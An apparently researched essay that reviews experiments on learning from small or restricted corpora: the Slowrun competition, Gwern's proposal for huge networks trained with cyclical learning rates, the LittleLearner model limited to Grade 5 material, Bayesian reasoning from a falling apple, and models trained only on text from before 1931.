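In 2026, the research group Q Labs turned the problem into an open competition called the NanoGPT Slowrun. Entrants train models on 100 million tokens of web text, about 75 million words, with no limit on time or computation. The entrant whose model has the lowest loss on held-out text wins.

By 19 March, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency. An ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter networks, totaling 18 billion parameters, performed as well as a standard model would have with a billion tokens.

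In June, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more elaborate method, which obtains many networks from a few long training runs. In each run, the learning rate repeatedly falls over two epochs and then jumps back up. The researchers save a copy of the network at each low point, when it has settled into a good solution, and the next jump pushes it towards a different one. After the first few cycles, each copy also learns from the predictions of the copy before it. Finally, the researchers combine the copies, giving more weight to those that correct the others' mistakes.

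| Training on 100 million tokens | Loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| One network, 1 epoch | 3.802 | not reported |
| One network, 4 epochs | 3.365 | not reported |
| Eight separate networks, 32 epochs each | 3.048 | about 10 × |
| The new method, 256 epochs in all | 3.003 | about 12 × |
| The new method, 960 epochs in all | 2.987 | about 12.9 × |

More than half of the total improvement came from the first four epochs. Going from 256 to 960 epochs lowered the loss by only 0.016. The June paper also gives a data efficiency of 16 based on three question-and-answer benchmarks, but that figure is less reliable because the standard error on each benchmark was about one percentage point.

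These multiples depend on the model chosen for comparison. The June paper uses nanochat. A commenter in Hacker News' *NanoGPT Slowrun* thread asked why the earlier comparison used modded-nanogpt, which its developers had optimised for training speed. The March and June figures may therefore have different baselines. Neither figure tests the 16-fold ceiling on repeated text, which applies to a single network.

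The researchers also used a small sample of held-out text to decide how much weight to give each copy. This gave the system some information from outside the training text, though the sample came from the same source and the copies never trained on it.

The network passes each token through a block of ten layers five times before sending it to the last layers. In the two-hop experiments, reusing layers helped Zhang and colleagues' small transformers join separately learned facts, and it may do so here too. But Mandal and colleagues measured prediction and general benchmark scores, which don't show how much of the gain came from joining facts and how much from absorbing the text better.

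### How much language a child needs

Children learn to speak from fewer than 100 million words, according to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. Spread over the first 13 years of life, 100 million words is about 21,000 a day. Language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words and still do worse than people on many tests.

The Slowrun corpus is therefore about the size of a child's experience of language. Even if Slowrun's 12.9-fold gain applied fully to the abilities children acquire, a gap of 78 to 775 times would remain.

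The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, invites researchers to narrow this gap. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) describes its two main tracks, in which models train on at most 10 million or 100 million words of text and are judged largely on grammar. Another track lets a small model learn by interacting with a larger one, which supplies outside information. The round that Warstadt and colleagues report drew more than 30 entries.

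The comparison with children is not entirely fair, because a child can also see and touch things, ask questions and choose what to attend to. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist known for predicting early on that larger language models would keep improving, argues in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that none of these advantages explains the gap. The essay was online by June 2026, although parts of it describe the state of AI in 2024.

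He points out that most sensory input is repetitive, and that deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Children are also fairly bad at choosing what to learn from, and will watch the same video hundreds of times.

Evolution is harder to dismiss, because natural selection has shaped the brain a child is born with, and that counts here as outside information. Gwern replies that the human brain looks like an enlarged primate brain, and that the search for many specialised inborn modules has failed. This counts against inborn knowledge of particular subjects, but evolution might still have supplied a better general way of learning.

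### Gwern's proposal

Gwern believes that language models generalise worse than people because they memorise too well. A large model can recite a page after training on it once, which most people can't do. Training moves the parameters towards the nearest solution that lowers the loss, and in trillions of tokens there is always another fact or statistical shortcut to learn. These shortcuts work on most text, so the model can keep improving without finding the underlying rules. This would explain why a model with more general knowledge than any person still makes elementary mistakes.

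He therefore proposes that AI companies do nearly the opposite of what they do now, and train a network with more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words. The text should be as varied as possible, with repetition and poor material removed, so that memorising one passage helps little with the next.

The learning rate would rise and fall in cycles. At its highest, it would throw the network out of its current solution, which Gwern calls catapulting. As it fell, the network would settle into another solution. Many different parameter settings can implement the same simple rule, while a memorised list requires much more exact settings. The network should therefore leave memorised solutions easily and tend to stay in a general one once it reaches it.

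At 10 trillion parameters, the network would have about 75,000 for every token of text, compared with 18 in each Slowrun network. Gwern gives several reasons for using such a large network. Larger networks generally learn more from each example. A mathematical result also suggests that networks need far more parameters than usual to fit their data smoothly. With fewer, a tiny change to an input can make the network misclassify it, and estimates suggest that common image classifiers are at least 100 times too small. Finally, a network must retain facts long enough to relate them. One that keeps forgetting and relearning A, B and C will have trouble discovering that A + B = C.

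Gwern's case is stronger than its speculative tone might suggest. The arithmetic networks replaced a memorised list with a rule, and children show that some learners can do a great deal with 100 million words. He also cites the Stanford and Slowrun experiments, in which larger networks, repeated text and strong regularisation all helped. If he is right, current models fall short because their training never forces them to work out what their text implies, and more text would only postpone the problem.

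The resulting model would know few facts, so it would do poorly on tests of general knowledge. But once it had learned to generalise, developers could shrink it and then train it on an ordinary large corpus to teach it the facts it lacks.

The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, restates the argument without the analogy to the brain. In this version, current models generalise worse than people because they have not grokked their main subjects. Grokking requires a very large network and a small data set, but the leading companies use comparatively small networks and enormous data sets, so somebody should try the reverse. Goedecke is unsure whether Gwern is right but hopes a large company will find out.

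### Reasons for doubt

Goedecke calls it an open question whether language has short rules like the one behind an arithmetic table, but thinks it probably does, since its structure reflects both the world and the way people think. But ordinary text also contains many facts that follow no rule, and a network can only memorise those.

The arithmetic experiments point to another problem with the proposal. Gwern wants the corpus to contain only the minimum text for each skill, so that the network learns many skills at once. But the networks of Varma and colleagues lost the rule below a critical number of examples, however strong the weight decay. A small corpus that covers everything could easily fall below this threshold for most subjects.

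The arithmetic results did not show that a bigger network learns a better rule. In Song and Ye's experiments, the larger networks were the ones that generalised late.

The Stanford results are the most direct evidence on network size. If Kim and colleagues' formula holds, increasing a network from 1.4 billion parameters to 100 trillion would lower the loss by only about 0.04. However, they fitted the formula to just four sizes, up to 1.4 billion parameters, and a smooth curve can't predict a sudden change at larger sizes, which is what Gwern is betting on. He also doubts that average loss is the right measure, because even small models seem to predict the next token better than people do while being much worse at most tasks.

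Goedecke cites BabyLM's record as evidence against the proposal. After four years, he writes, the challenge "largely does not work", meaning that nobody has produced a model with a dramatic leap in generalisation. He also cites an experiment in which a 9-billion-parameter model trained on limited data made no great jump. He expects Gwern to answer that all these networks were much too small and perhaps trained too briefly. That answer is consistent with the theory, but it also means that no affordable language model can provide evidence against it. BabyLM is also a limited test because it emphasises grammar.

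The comparison with the brain gives little support for a figure of 100 trillion parameters. Gwern mentions that number as an extremely loose estimate for the human brain, but a parameter is a single number that stays fixed once training ends, while a synapse, the connection between two nerve cells, keeps changing. He notes that one synapse may be equivalent to thousands of parameters. He also points out that ravens and parrots behave very intelligently despite their small brains, which suggests that size is not decisive. His other arguments for a very large network don't depend on the brain, but they don't support a more precise number either.

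### A run that would look like a failure

Gwern expects the network to do badly on held-out problems for most of its training. Its loss on the corpus would jump each time the learning rate rose and then fall to a new low. Eventually the network would begin to generalise across many tasks at about the same time, but researchers who stopped before then would conclude that the method had failed.

A negative result is hard to interpret because more training might always have helped. Nanda and colleagues could see a network forming the rule while the loss was flat, but only because they already knew what rule to look for. Gwern concedes that existing internal measures of grokking are noisy, specific to particular problems, or take too much compute to use on large models.

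Goedecke thinks paying for the run would be as hard as building it. A company might have to spend billions of dollars over weeks or months with nothing to show for it. He puts the total cost at a few tens of billions of dollars, while an estimate he got from Fable, an AI model, was $3 billion to $10 billion.

The computation required depends heavily on the number of epochs, or passes over the text. Muennighoff and colleagues use a rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, a network with 10 trillion parameters would need about 8 × 10²¹ operations for one pass over 0.1 billion words, slightly fewer than they used for one of their own runs in 2023. But Nanda's arithmetic network needed about 14,000 epochs. If the large network needed as many, its training would take about 15 times the computation Goedecke assumes for training a current model on 25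 trillion tokens. A network with 100 trillion parameters would take about 150 times as much as that current model.

By his figures, that would take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about five weeks or a year, respectively. The real time would probably be longer, because training steps have to run one after another and extra chips can't speed up each step very much. Gwern would prefer a single epoch if there were enough varied text, and suggests several only as a fallback. A network may not be able to memorise first and generalise later in such a short run.

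Gwern writes that there is essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion parameters, or on cyclical learning rates in large models. Goedecke guesses that the leading companies haven't tried the idea, partly because the engineering problems of such a large network are probably unsolved.

The June Slowrun paper used one important part of the recipe, a learning rate that rises and falls repeatedly during training on a small corpus. Its results improved gradually, with no sudden leap. Mandal and colleagues also found that when one run went on for too many cycles, the later copies were individually worse. This is mildly discouraging for Gwern's theory, but they were not testing it, and their networks had less than a five-thousandth of the parameters he wants.

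He suggests two much cheaper tests. The first uses arithmetic, because problems are easy to generate and language models tend to solve them with a mix of memorised answers and rough methods. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1 per cent of problems and compare ordinary training with catapulting as they increased the scale. The catapulted models might be worse at first, even on average, so the researchers would check whether their errors on the hard problems fall fast enough to overtake the others eventually. They could then look inside the best model for a genuine method of calculation, as Nanda and colleagues did.

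The second test uses small image classifiers. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can usually fool these networks. Small networks trained to resist such changes generally become less accurate on ordinary images. If catapulting leads to the right rules, even a small network should become both accurate and hard to fool. Gwern says that few other theories predict this, and that one graphics processor would be enough to test the simplest type of network extensively.

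## A model taught only elementary-school material

In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained a language model of the same name on a long corpus that covers very few ideas, whereas Gwern wants a short corpus that covers as many as possible. They took educational web pages and removed, as far as they could, everything that American schools teach after Grade 5, when pupils are 10 or 11. This left 88 billion tokens for training. They then tested the model on mathematics up to Grade 8, which pupils finish at about 14.

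The corpus contains roughly 66 billion words, about 660 times the language a child encounters in 13 years. This gave the model plenty of text from which to learn English and limited only the range of ideas. A cut-off date doesn't restrict ideas in this way. The training data for Talkie, another model, ends in 1930 but could still include advanced mathematics.

### How the researchers filtered the text

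The pages came from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection with 6.95 billion samples. Judging all of them with a large language model would have cost about $46 million, so the researchers used Google's Gemini on only part of the collection, with prompts based on the US school standards. They then trained two cheaper classifiers to reproduce its results. The full filter has five stages.

| Stage | What it removes | Example of a removed page |
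|---|---|---|
| Word ages | Pages where more than 5% of the words are ones people usually learn after the age of 12 | An article on chemical signals in the brain |
| Fast classifier | Pages that look too advanced on a quick check | A home brewer's question about cooling equipment |
| Slower classifier | Pages that look too advanced on a more thorough check | A news story about children who put Lego up their noses |
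| Symbol search | Pages with notation such as 2x + 3 = 7, x², √x or f(x) | A physics problem about a speeding car |
| Word frequencies | Pages with words that are much commoner in advanced text | A page about Darwin Day |

For the last stage, the researchers compared how often each word occurs in the advanced pages and in the pages that had passed so far. A word eight times as common in the advanced pages as in the others scores log₂ 8 = 3. The researchers had about 100 billion tokens left, more than they needed, so they could drop pages containing high-scoring words.

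This selection reflects knowledge from Gemini and the writers of the school standards, so it counts as outside information. But it only removes ideas, so it can't explain any success above Grade 5.

The filter also removes some practice in reasoning. One removed page contains the puzzle of finding a counterfeit among twelve coins in three weighings. The page also discusses programming, which may be why the classifier rejected it, but a ten-year-old could understand the puzzle.

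### Checks for leakage

If the filter had let advanced lessons into the training data, the model could later recall them and seem to have worked them out. Li and colleagues first ran the filter on 460 passages of known grade level from textbooks and recommended reading. It kept none of the passages from above Grade 5 and only about 35 per cent of the elementary ones. The elementary passages it kept had a median length of 115 words and averaged 13 words per sentence, compared with 205 and 22 for those it removed. The corpus is therefore simpler than what a Grade 5 pupil can be expected to read.

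The researchers had used these passages while building the filter, so they also tested it on an independent collection. The filter kept about 150 (2.48 per cent) of 6,000 passages for older pupils. Roughly half of these were stray text from web pages, and another quarter were simple stories. Li and colleagues judged that only three contained ideas that were too advanced. These dealt with fractions, the exterior angles of polygons and negative temperatures. The count of three may be slightly high, because American pupils start adding fractions by Grade 5.

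A search of LittleLearner's corpus for 126 technical phrases from the standards for later grades, such as "kinetic energy" and "Pythagorean theorem", found at least one in only 0.09 per cent of passages. If those passages are of average length, they hold about 80 million tokens, nearly as much text as the whole Slowrun corpus. Most of them probably mention a term without teaching it. The classifiers, released as the *LittleCurriculum Filter*, come with a warning that they work on whole documents and that a single sentence gives them little information. An advanced remark on an otherwise simple page could therefore get through. LittleLearner's training data contains some advanced material, though very little.

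### The model and its control

LittleLearner has 5 billion parameters and was trained from scratch, mostly without a teacher model. In the last phase of pretraining, however, 9 per cent of the text was mathematics and instructions that Gemini had rewritten to stay within Grade 5. The researchers also trained a control model of the same design and size on 88 billion tokens from the same collection without the grade filter.

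The two models give very different answers to advanced questions. The control describes Schrödinger's cat as a thought experiment in quantum mechanics, while LittleLearner calls it "a cat with two faces". Asked about E = mc², LittleLearner says it is the name of both a mathematical constant and a *Star Wars* character. It gives these answers without indicating that its training didn't cover the topics. On science questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, LittleLearner's accuracy falls sharply on subjects outside the elementary curriculum, while the control's does not.

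The narrow corpus did help LittleLearner predict elementary-school text. The control's loss on such text was 0.644 bits per byte (a byte is roughly one letter), according to the model card the LittleLearner project published for it, while LittleLearner's was 0.536. A version of LittleLearner with only 0.6 billion parameters reached 0.622, according to the project's card for the smallest control, so it predicted the text better than a control eight times its size. The gain was in absorbing the text, and the test material probably resembled LittleLearner's own training pages.

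The main test of mathematics was MathCAMPS, a set of artificial problems, each matched to one item in the US standards. Li and colleagues first removed problems that contained their own answer and groups of problems with fewer than 30 different answers, because a model could guess the answers in those groups. They also removed a Grade 6 group whose problems were really simple subtraction, such as how many grapes a farmer has left after selling 78 of 414.

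After fine-tuning, LittleLearner solved 34.0 per cent of the problems up to Grade 5 on its first attempt and 6.0 per cent of those above that level. It therefore failed about two-thirds of the time on the mathematics it had been taught, though it could often find the answer with more tries. For a separate chat version, the LittleLearner card gives 31.4 per cent on the first attempt and 78.7 per cent when only one of 64 attempts had to be correct.

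### Attempts to go beyond Grade 5

Li and colleagues first trained versions of the model with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters. Larger versions did much better on problems up to Grade 5 and somewhat better at Grades 6 and 7, but all three scored near zero at Grade 8. The smallest version even outperformed the control on elementary problems. The researchers suggest this is because a small network has limited capacity, and LittleLearner didn't have to use any of it for algebra or calculus.

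Larger models may have scored better on Grades 6 and 7 because much of that material is elementary arithmetic, and the corpus already contained the methods. One Grade 6 standard, for example, requires pupils to do familiar calculations fluently, but a test that marks only the final answer doesn't measure fluency.

The researchers then fine-tuned LittleLearner on 108,000 elementary word problems with worked solutions and 526,000 questions about short texts. Next, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model tried each problem several times and was rewarded for attempts that reached the right answer, making such attempts more likely. One copy of LittleLearner practised on problems up to Grade 5, while another copy and the control practised on problems from all grades.

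Both copies of LittleLearner improved on elementary problems. On problems above Grade 5, they gained only a little, while the control gained much more. Practising on advanced problems gave LittleLearner no advantage over practising on elementary ones.

This sounds like strong evidence that the model couldn't learn advanced mathematics, but the training gave it little chance to. Reinforcement learning of this kind compares successful attempts with failed ones, so it learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. After every 150 to 300 steps, the researchers also limited the practice set to problems that the model had solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. If LittleLearner could solve a problem once in a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one success in 16 was

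1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15 per cent.

Most such problems would have dropped out, so the two copies may have ended up practising on fairly similar problems, even though one began with a much wider choice. The control could solve more of the advanced problems from the start, so it could learn from more of them.

Neither copy received worked solutions from Grades 6 to 8 during fine-tuning. The advanced training gave the model only questions and whether its answers were correct. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities at all. One reason, which Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out in *MATH-Beyond*, is that existing models already solve nearly every problem on common mathematics tests if they get 1,024 attempts.

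Examples in the prompt did no better. The researchers wrote solutions by hand, put three before each test problem, and varied how much of the working the solutions showed.

| Contents of the prompt | Correct up to Grade 5 | Correct above Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 34.0% | 6.0% |
| Three solutions in ordinary sentences | 36.8% | 5.9% |
| Three solutions in bare equations | 17.0% | 1.6% |
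| Three answers without working | 9.2% | 0.2% |

LittleLearner copied the form of the examples. When the examples in the prompt gave only answers, its responses shrank from an average of 352 characters to 41, and it lost the benefit of writing out the steps. It seems not to have picked up any new method. The appendix describes hand-written solutions only for 43 standards up to Grade 5, so it is unclear whether the examples ever demonstrated an advanced method.

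The researchers also gave the model explanations written by Gemini, each describing a method in three to five sentences. The one for long division worked through 3,432 ÷ 12 digit by digit. These explanations changed neither the model's responses nor its scores. This doesn't show that the methods are beyond the model, since, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, a model of this size may be worse at learning from its prompt than the largest ones.

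Finally, Li and colleagues gave both models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Up to Grade 3, LittleLearner solved essentially every problem the control did. At Grade 8, it solved fewer than half as many problems as the control according to the main text, but about two-thirds as many according to the appendix. Some of these successes may be luck, since a model can reach the right number by the wrong method.

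Under either figure, more attempts would hardly have helped, because both models gained almost nothing after about 100 attempts. If LittleLearner had a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would have about a 10 per cent chance of solving it within 100 attempts and a 64 per cent chance within 1,024. If there had been many such problems, the score would have kept rising after 100 attempts.

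### What could be worked out from Grade 5 knowledge?

A low score at Grade 8 can mean that the model lacks a concept or a piece of notation that its corpus never supplied, or that it had everything it needed and failed to draw the conclusion. Unlike the scores, individual problems can show which of these happened.

A typical Grade 8 problem is to solve 5x + 3 = 2x + 18. In words, five bags of marbles and 3 loose marbles make the same number as two bags and 18 loose marbles, and every bag holds the same number. Removing two bags from each side leaves three bags and 3 marbles equal to 18 marbles. Removing 3 marbles from each side leaves three bags equal to 15 marbles, so each bag holds 5. This takes only subtraction, division and the idea that two equal amounts stay equal if the same thing is taken from both, all of which a Grade 5 pupil knows. Mathematicians solved equations in words for centuries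 before anyone used letters for unknown numbers.

Nothing in elementary arithmetic implies that x stands for a number or that 5x means 5 times x. People chose these conventions of algebraic notation, and the filter removed pages that used them, so the model can't work them out however long it reasons about the corpus.

But the problem gives some evidence about its notation. A pupil who has never seen 5x might read it as a two-digit number with x as the last digit. The equation then becomes 53 + x = 38 + x, which is impossible. If 5x meant 5 + x, it would become x + 8 = x + 20, which is also impossible. Only the third reading, 5 times x, gives a solution. A patient learner that assumed the problem had a solution could therefore discover the convention, although the new information would come from the problem and not from the corpus. The notation in "What is 2³?" can't be worked out this way,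 because 23, 6 and 8 are all possible answers.

Other parts of Grade 8 need no new notation. Suppose the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle are 3 and 4, and we want to find the third. Four copies of the triangle fit into the corners of a square with sides of 7, so that each side of the square is made up of a 3 and a 4. They leave a tilted square in the middle, whose sides are the unknown length. Each triangle is half of a 3 by 4 rectangle, so its area is 6. The four triangles cover 24 of the large square's 49 units, which leaves 25 for the tilted square, so the unknown length is 5.

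Every calculation here is elementary, and the hard part is thinking of the drawing. A learner that never thinks of it has failed to derive a consequence of what it knows, which more reflection could in principle fix. But a learner that has never seen the notation for a cube needs someone to explain it.

Li and colleagues have some evidence that the form of a problem matters. On one group of Grade 7 problems with decimals, LittleLearner did worse on bare arithmetic than on story problems, while the control did about equally well on both. The researchers also checked that the advanced problems were as easy to read as the elementary ones. But that check measures the lengths of words and sentences, so it would treat notation like 5x as easy to read because it is short.

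To keep the explanations in the prompts at Grade 5 level, the researchers told Gemini not to use letters for unknown numbers. An explanation might therefore have taught LittleLearner how to solve the marble problem without giving it the missing notation or showing it that 5x + 3 = 2x + 18 is the same problem.

### Did the corpus set the limit?

Li and colleagues conclude that, in the settings they tested, the pretraining text set the limit on the model's abilities, rather than the method applied afterwards. The control model had the same design and went through the same kinds of training but did much better above Grade 5, which is good evidence that the text made a large difference.

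A model may be bad at arithmetic because of how it splits numbers into tokens, so the researchers also trained 2-billion-parameter versions of both models that read each digit separately. On the first attempt at advanced problems, LittleLearner's score rose only from 1.1 to 1.8 per cent, while the control's rose from 4.6 to 10.3 per cent, so the way the models split numbers does not explain the gap between them. But this change more than doubled the control's score with the same text, so the text was not the only thing limiting the control's score.

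LittleLearner may not have reached the limit of what its text implies. It failed most elementary problems on the first attempt, and an advanced problem often needs several elementary steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will get five in a row right only about 33 per cent of the time. A model that made fewer slips might solve more of the advanced problems after training on the same 88 billion tokens. The largest version had only 5 billion parameters, and the researchers trained it for 100 hours on eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which is very little by commercial standards.

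Grade levels are also an imperfect guide to what a model should be able to derive. LittleLearner was better at dividing by two-digit numbers than by one-digit numbers, although children learn one-digit division as preparation for two-digit division. *CurLL* (2025), a related data set, could help show which skills a model needs for which others. It contains 23.4 billion tokens of synthetic text in five stages, for ages 5 to 10, and includes a map of how more than 1,300 skills depend on one another.

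None of the methods Li and colleagues tried let the model build on its own conclusions. Each of the 1,024 attempts started afresh, so the model couldn't use a good idea from one attempt in the next. A pupil who discovers the drawing with the tilted square, by contrast, can write it down and use it on the next triangle. The researchers leave for later work whether LittleLearner could recombine what it knows through reflection and exploration, without new data. The model became public in August 2026, and no follow-up study seems to have appeared yet.

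Such a study would have one advantage over the work on two-hop facts and rewritten web pages, because elementary arithmetic can check many of the advanced answers. To test whether x is 5 in the equation above, the model only has to calculate that 5 × 5 + 3 and 2 × 5 + 18 are both 28. It could keep the solutions that pass, train on them and try harder problems, although its arithmetic would have to become more reliable first.

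Li and colleagues also suggest teaching the model algebraic notation after its elementary training and measuring how quickly it learns. If a few pages on the meaning of x enabled it to solve Grade 8 equations, the notation would have been the main obstacle. If it still failed, even when the same problems were written as stories about marbles, the obstacle would be its limited ability to reason from what it already knows.

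## A model that stops at 1930 and the discoveries made later

LittleLearner removed ideas from its corpus by difficulty. Other researchers remove them by date, training a model only on text published by a certain year. If such a model arrives at a discovery that scientists made after that year, the older text must have implied or at least suggested it.

### General relativity from a falling apple

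Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, made a bold claim about how much a reasoner could learn from little evidence. His essay *That Alien Message* (2008) imagines a large team of cryptographers and physicists who receive a signal from space one bit at a time. After 16,384 bits, the signal starts to repeat approximately. The team divides the signal into groups of 32 bits and finds that the first two groups differ in only 7 places, while random groups would differ in about 16. They guess that the signal is a picture, then notice that it changes less in one direction than in the other. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, such a team could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames.

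Yudkowsky goes further, writing that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would be considering general relativity "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". General relativity is Einstein's 1915 theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky allows that the reasoner might still prefer Newton's simpler law.

His ideal reasoner is a Bayesian, which gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. One bit of evidence can at best rule out half of the hypotheses, so 40 perfectly chosen bits can single out one hypothesis in a trillion. A small webcam picture, with 640 × 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel, holds more than 7 million bits. By this standard, human scientists waste nearly all their evidence, though Einstein wasted less than his colleagues.

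The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied in 2023 that the apple passage is wrong or at least misleading, because a great many laws fit so little data. A short calculation supports him. Three frames give three heights, and exactly one curve of the form

height = a + bt + ct²

passes through any three heights at three different times t. The frames therefore can't even test whether the apple's acceleration is constant. More frames could, but they would not separate Newton from Einstein. Near the ground, the two theories' predictions for a falling apple differ by at most about a billionth of the distance fallen, which is a nanometre in a fall of one metre. If each point of the picture covers a millimetre, the difference is a million times too small to see.

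Bayes' rule shows what follows. Write E for Einstein's theory, N for Newton's and D for the video:

P(E | D) / P(N | D) = [P(E) / P(N)] × [P(D | E) / P(D | N)].

Both theories predict the same video, so the last factor is 1 and the reasoner's starting odds don't change. A common way to set those odds is to give a weight of 2^(−L) to a law that takes L bits to write down. If Einstein's law takes 100 bits more than Newton's, it starts out about 10³⁰ times less probable, and it remains so after any film of an apple.

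Yudkowsky could accept all of this, since he claimed only that general relativity would be under consideration. But a reasoner of this kind gives some weight to every law it can write down, so it is already considering general relativity before it sees the first frame. The claim is interesting only if the theory ranks high. Defenders argue that it might, because for anyone who already knows quantum theory and special relativity, a weak force like gravity has almost no other way to behave, and the extra 100 bits would shrink to very few. The reasoner would then need to have learned those two theories, which would be hard to do from a few pictures of an apple.

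A reasoner whose starting odds favoured physics like ours would need much less evidence, but those odds would be information from outside the data. Yudkowsky's reasoner also has unlimited computing power. There are about 2¹⁰⁰¹ possible descriptions of up to 1,000 bits, so no real machine could try them all. The evidence may determine the answer even when finding it would take far too much computation, as with the factors of a very long number.

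### Hassabis's test

The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He thinks success would show that the system had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI).

By the end of 1911, much of the material for the theory was in print.

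| Year | Published work |
|---|---|
| 1868 | Riemann's geometry of curved spaces |
| 1882 | Newcomb's figure for an unexplained turning of Mercury's orbit, 43 arcseconds a century |
| 1883 | Mach's attack on Newton's idea of absolute space |
| 1887 | Michelson and Morley's failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether |
| 1900 | Ricci and Levi-Civita's calculus for curved spaces |
| 1905 | Einstein's special relativity |
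| 1907 | Einstein's principle of equivalence |
| 1908 | Minkowski's treatment of space and time as a single geometry |
| 1911 | Einstein's first figure for the bending of starlight by the Sun, half the correct value |

Some of these results suggested several lines of inquiry, and a model would have to work out which to follow. Physicists thought light travelled through a medium called the ether. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many of them kept this view after the failed experiment of 1887, and that Hendrik Lorentz explained the result by proposing that objects shrink as they move through the ether. Mercury's orbit had led astronomers to look for an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. Ernst Mach had been criticising Newton's mechanics since 1868, according to Staley's *Ernst Mach on bodies and buckets* (2013), but he offered no new law of gravity.

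It would, however, start four years into Einstein's own work on gravity. The principle of equivalence says that someone in a small closed box can't tell whether the box is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space. After 1911, Einstein still had to add the idea that gravity is the shape of spacetime, and an equation for how matter determines that shape. In 1912 his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, pointed him to the work of Riemann and Ricci. The equation had to agree with Newton's law where gravity is weak, respect the conservation of energy, and keep its form however one labels points in space and time. Their 1913 attempt failed the last requirement and gave about 18 of Mercury's 43 arcseconds. Einstein found the right equation in November 1915.

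In the finished theory, each revolution turns a planet's orbit by the angle

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)],

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit, and e a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury makes 415 revolutions in a century, and 415 × 0.1035 is 43. Every number in this calculation was available in 1911, so the corpus contained a severe check on the theory before anyone had the theory to check.

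Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) calls general relativity's account of Mercury's orbit a postdiction, meaning an explanation of something already known. It still considers the result impressive because Einstein adjusted nothing to get it. The bending of starlight was a real prediction, and testing it required the eclipse of 1919. A model trained only on text up to 1911 could derive the theory and confirm it against Mercury's orbit, but it could not learn from that text what the eclipse would show.

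In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that a language model could even arrive at general relativity, the paper's case study. He argues that such models are good at finding patterns in data and increasingly good at formal proof, but lack a way to invent a new explanation when data are scarce. The Decoder reports that he nevertheless thinks a model could probably derive the theory if given Einstein's assumptions. That concession matters because a corpus from 1911 already contains one of the main assumptions, the principle of equivalence. Zahavy also supports his view with argument rather than an experiment.

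### Talkie

The experiment needs a capable model that has never read about the discovery. Telling a modern model to ignore what it knows doesn't work. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) says this is because models can't reliably judge which parts of their knowledge are too recent. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) adds that later knowledge is especially hard to suppress when it is only causally connected to the question. *TimeCapsule* (2026), which presents a model trained on text from 1800 to 1875, compares modern models' imitations of Victorians to costume drama, with old diction and modern assumptions.

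Researchers therefore train new models on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, the largest such model they knew of at the time. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Its corpus is about three times as long as LittleLearner's. The corpus includes general relativity, so talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test. Levine and colleagues suggest testing models like talkie on later inventions and discoveries, such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but they don't report doing so.

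The baseline was a second model with the same design, trained with the same amount of computation on modern web pages. It did better on average than the 1930 model. Removing questions that nobody in 1930 could have understood roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language and numeracy. Poor transcription of the old texts probably explains part of the remaining gap. In a separate comparison, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70 per cent.

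To see how well talkie anticipated the future, the researchers measured its loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The loss rose after 1930, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with other events, in which talkie's loss averaged 1.14 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.61 on later ones. At those averages, talkie gives a 50-letter description of a later event about 10 million times less probability than one of the same length for an earlier event.

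These figures confirm that talkie has less information about the years after 1930, but they don't measure foresight well. Descriptions of later events contain words such as "television" that were rare before 1931, and these words alone would raise the loss. A better test would check whether the model assigns a higher probability to what happened than to a plausible alternative written in the same vocabulary.

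Programming is a clearer case of doing something the corpus never describes. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on old text a few short example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was right. These models did far worse than matching models trained on modern text, though they improved slightly with size. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line or a small change to an example.

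The best of these changes involved a cipher. The prompt contained a program that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the task was to write one that decodes the result. Talkie copied the program and replaced a plus sign with a minus sign. It seems to have understood that subtraction undoes addition, which its corpus certainly covered, and applied this to a notation that the corpus lacked. But the notation and nearly all of the program came from the prompt, and with 100 attempts per problem, Talkie may also have changed the right character by luck.

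### How capable are these models?

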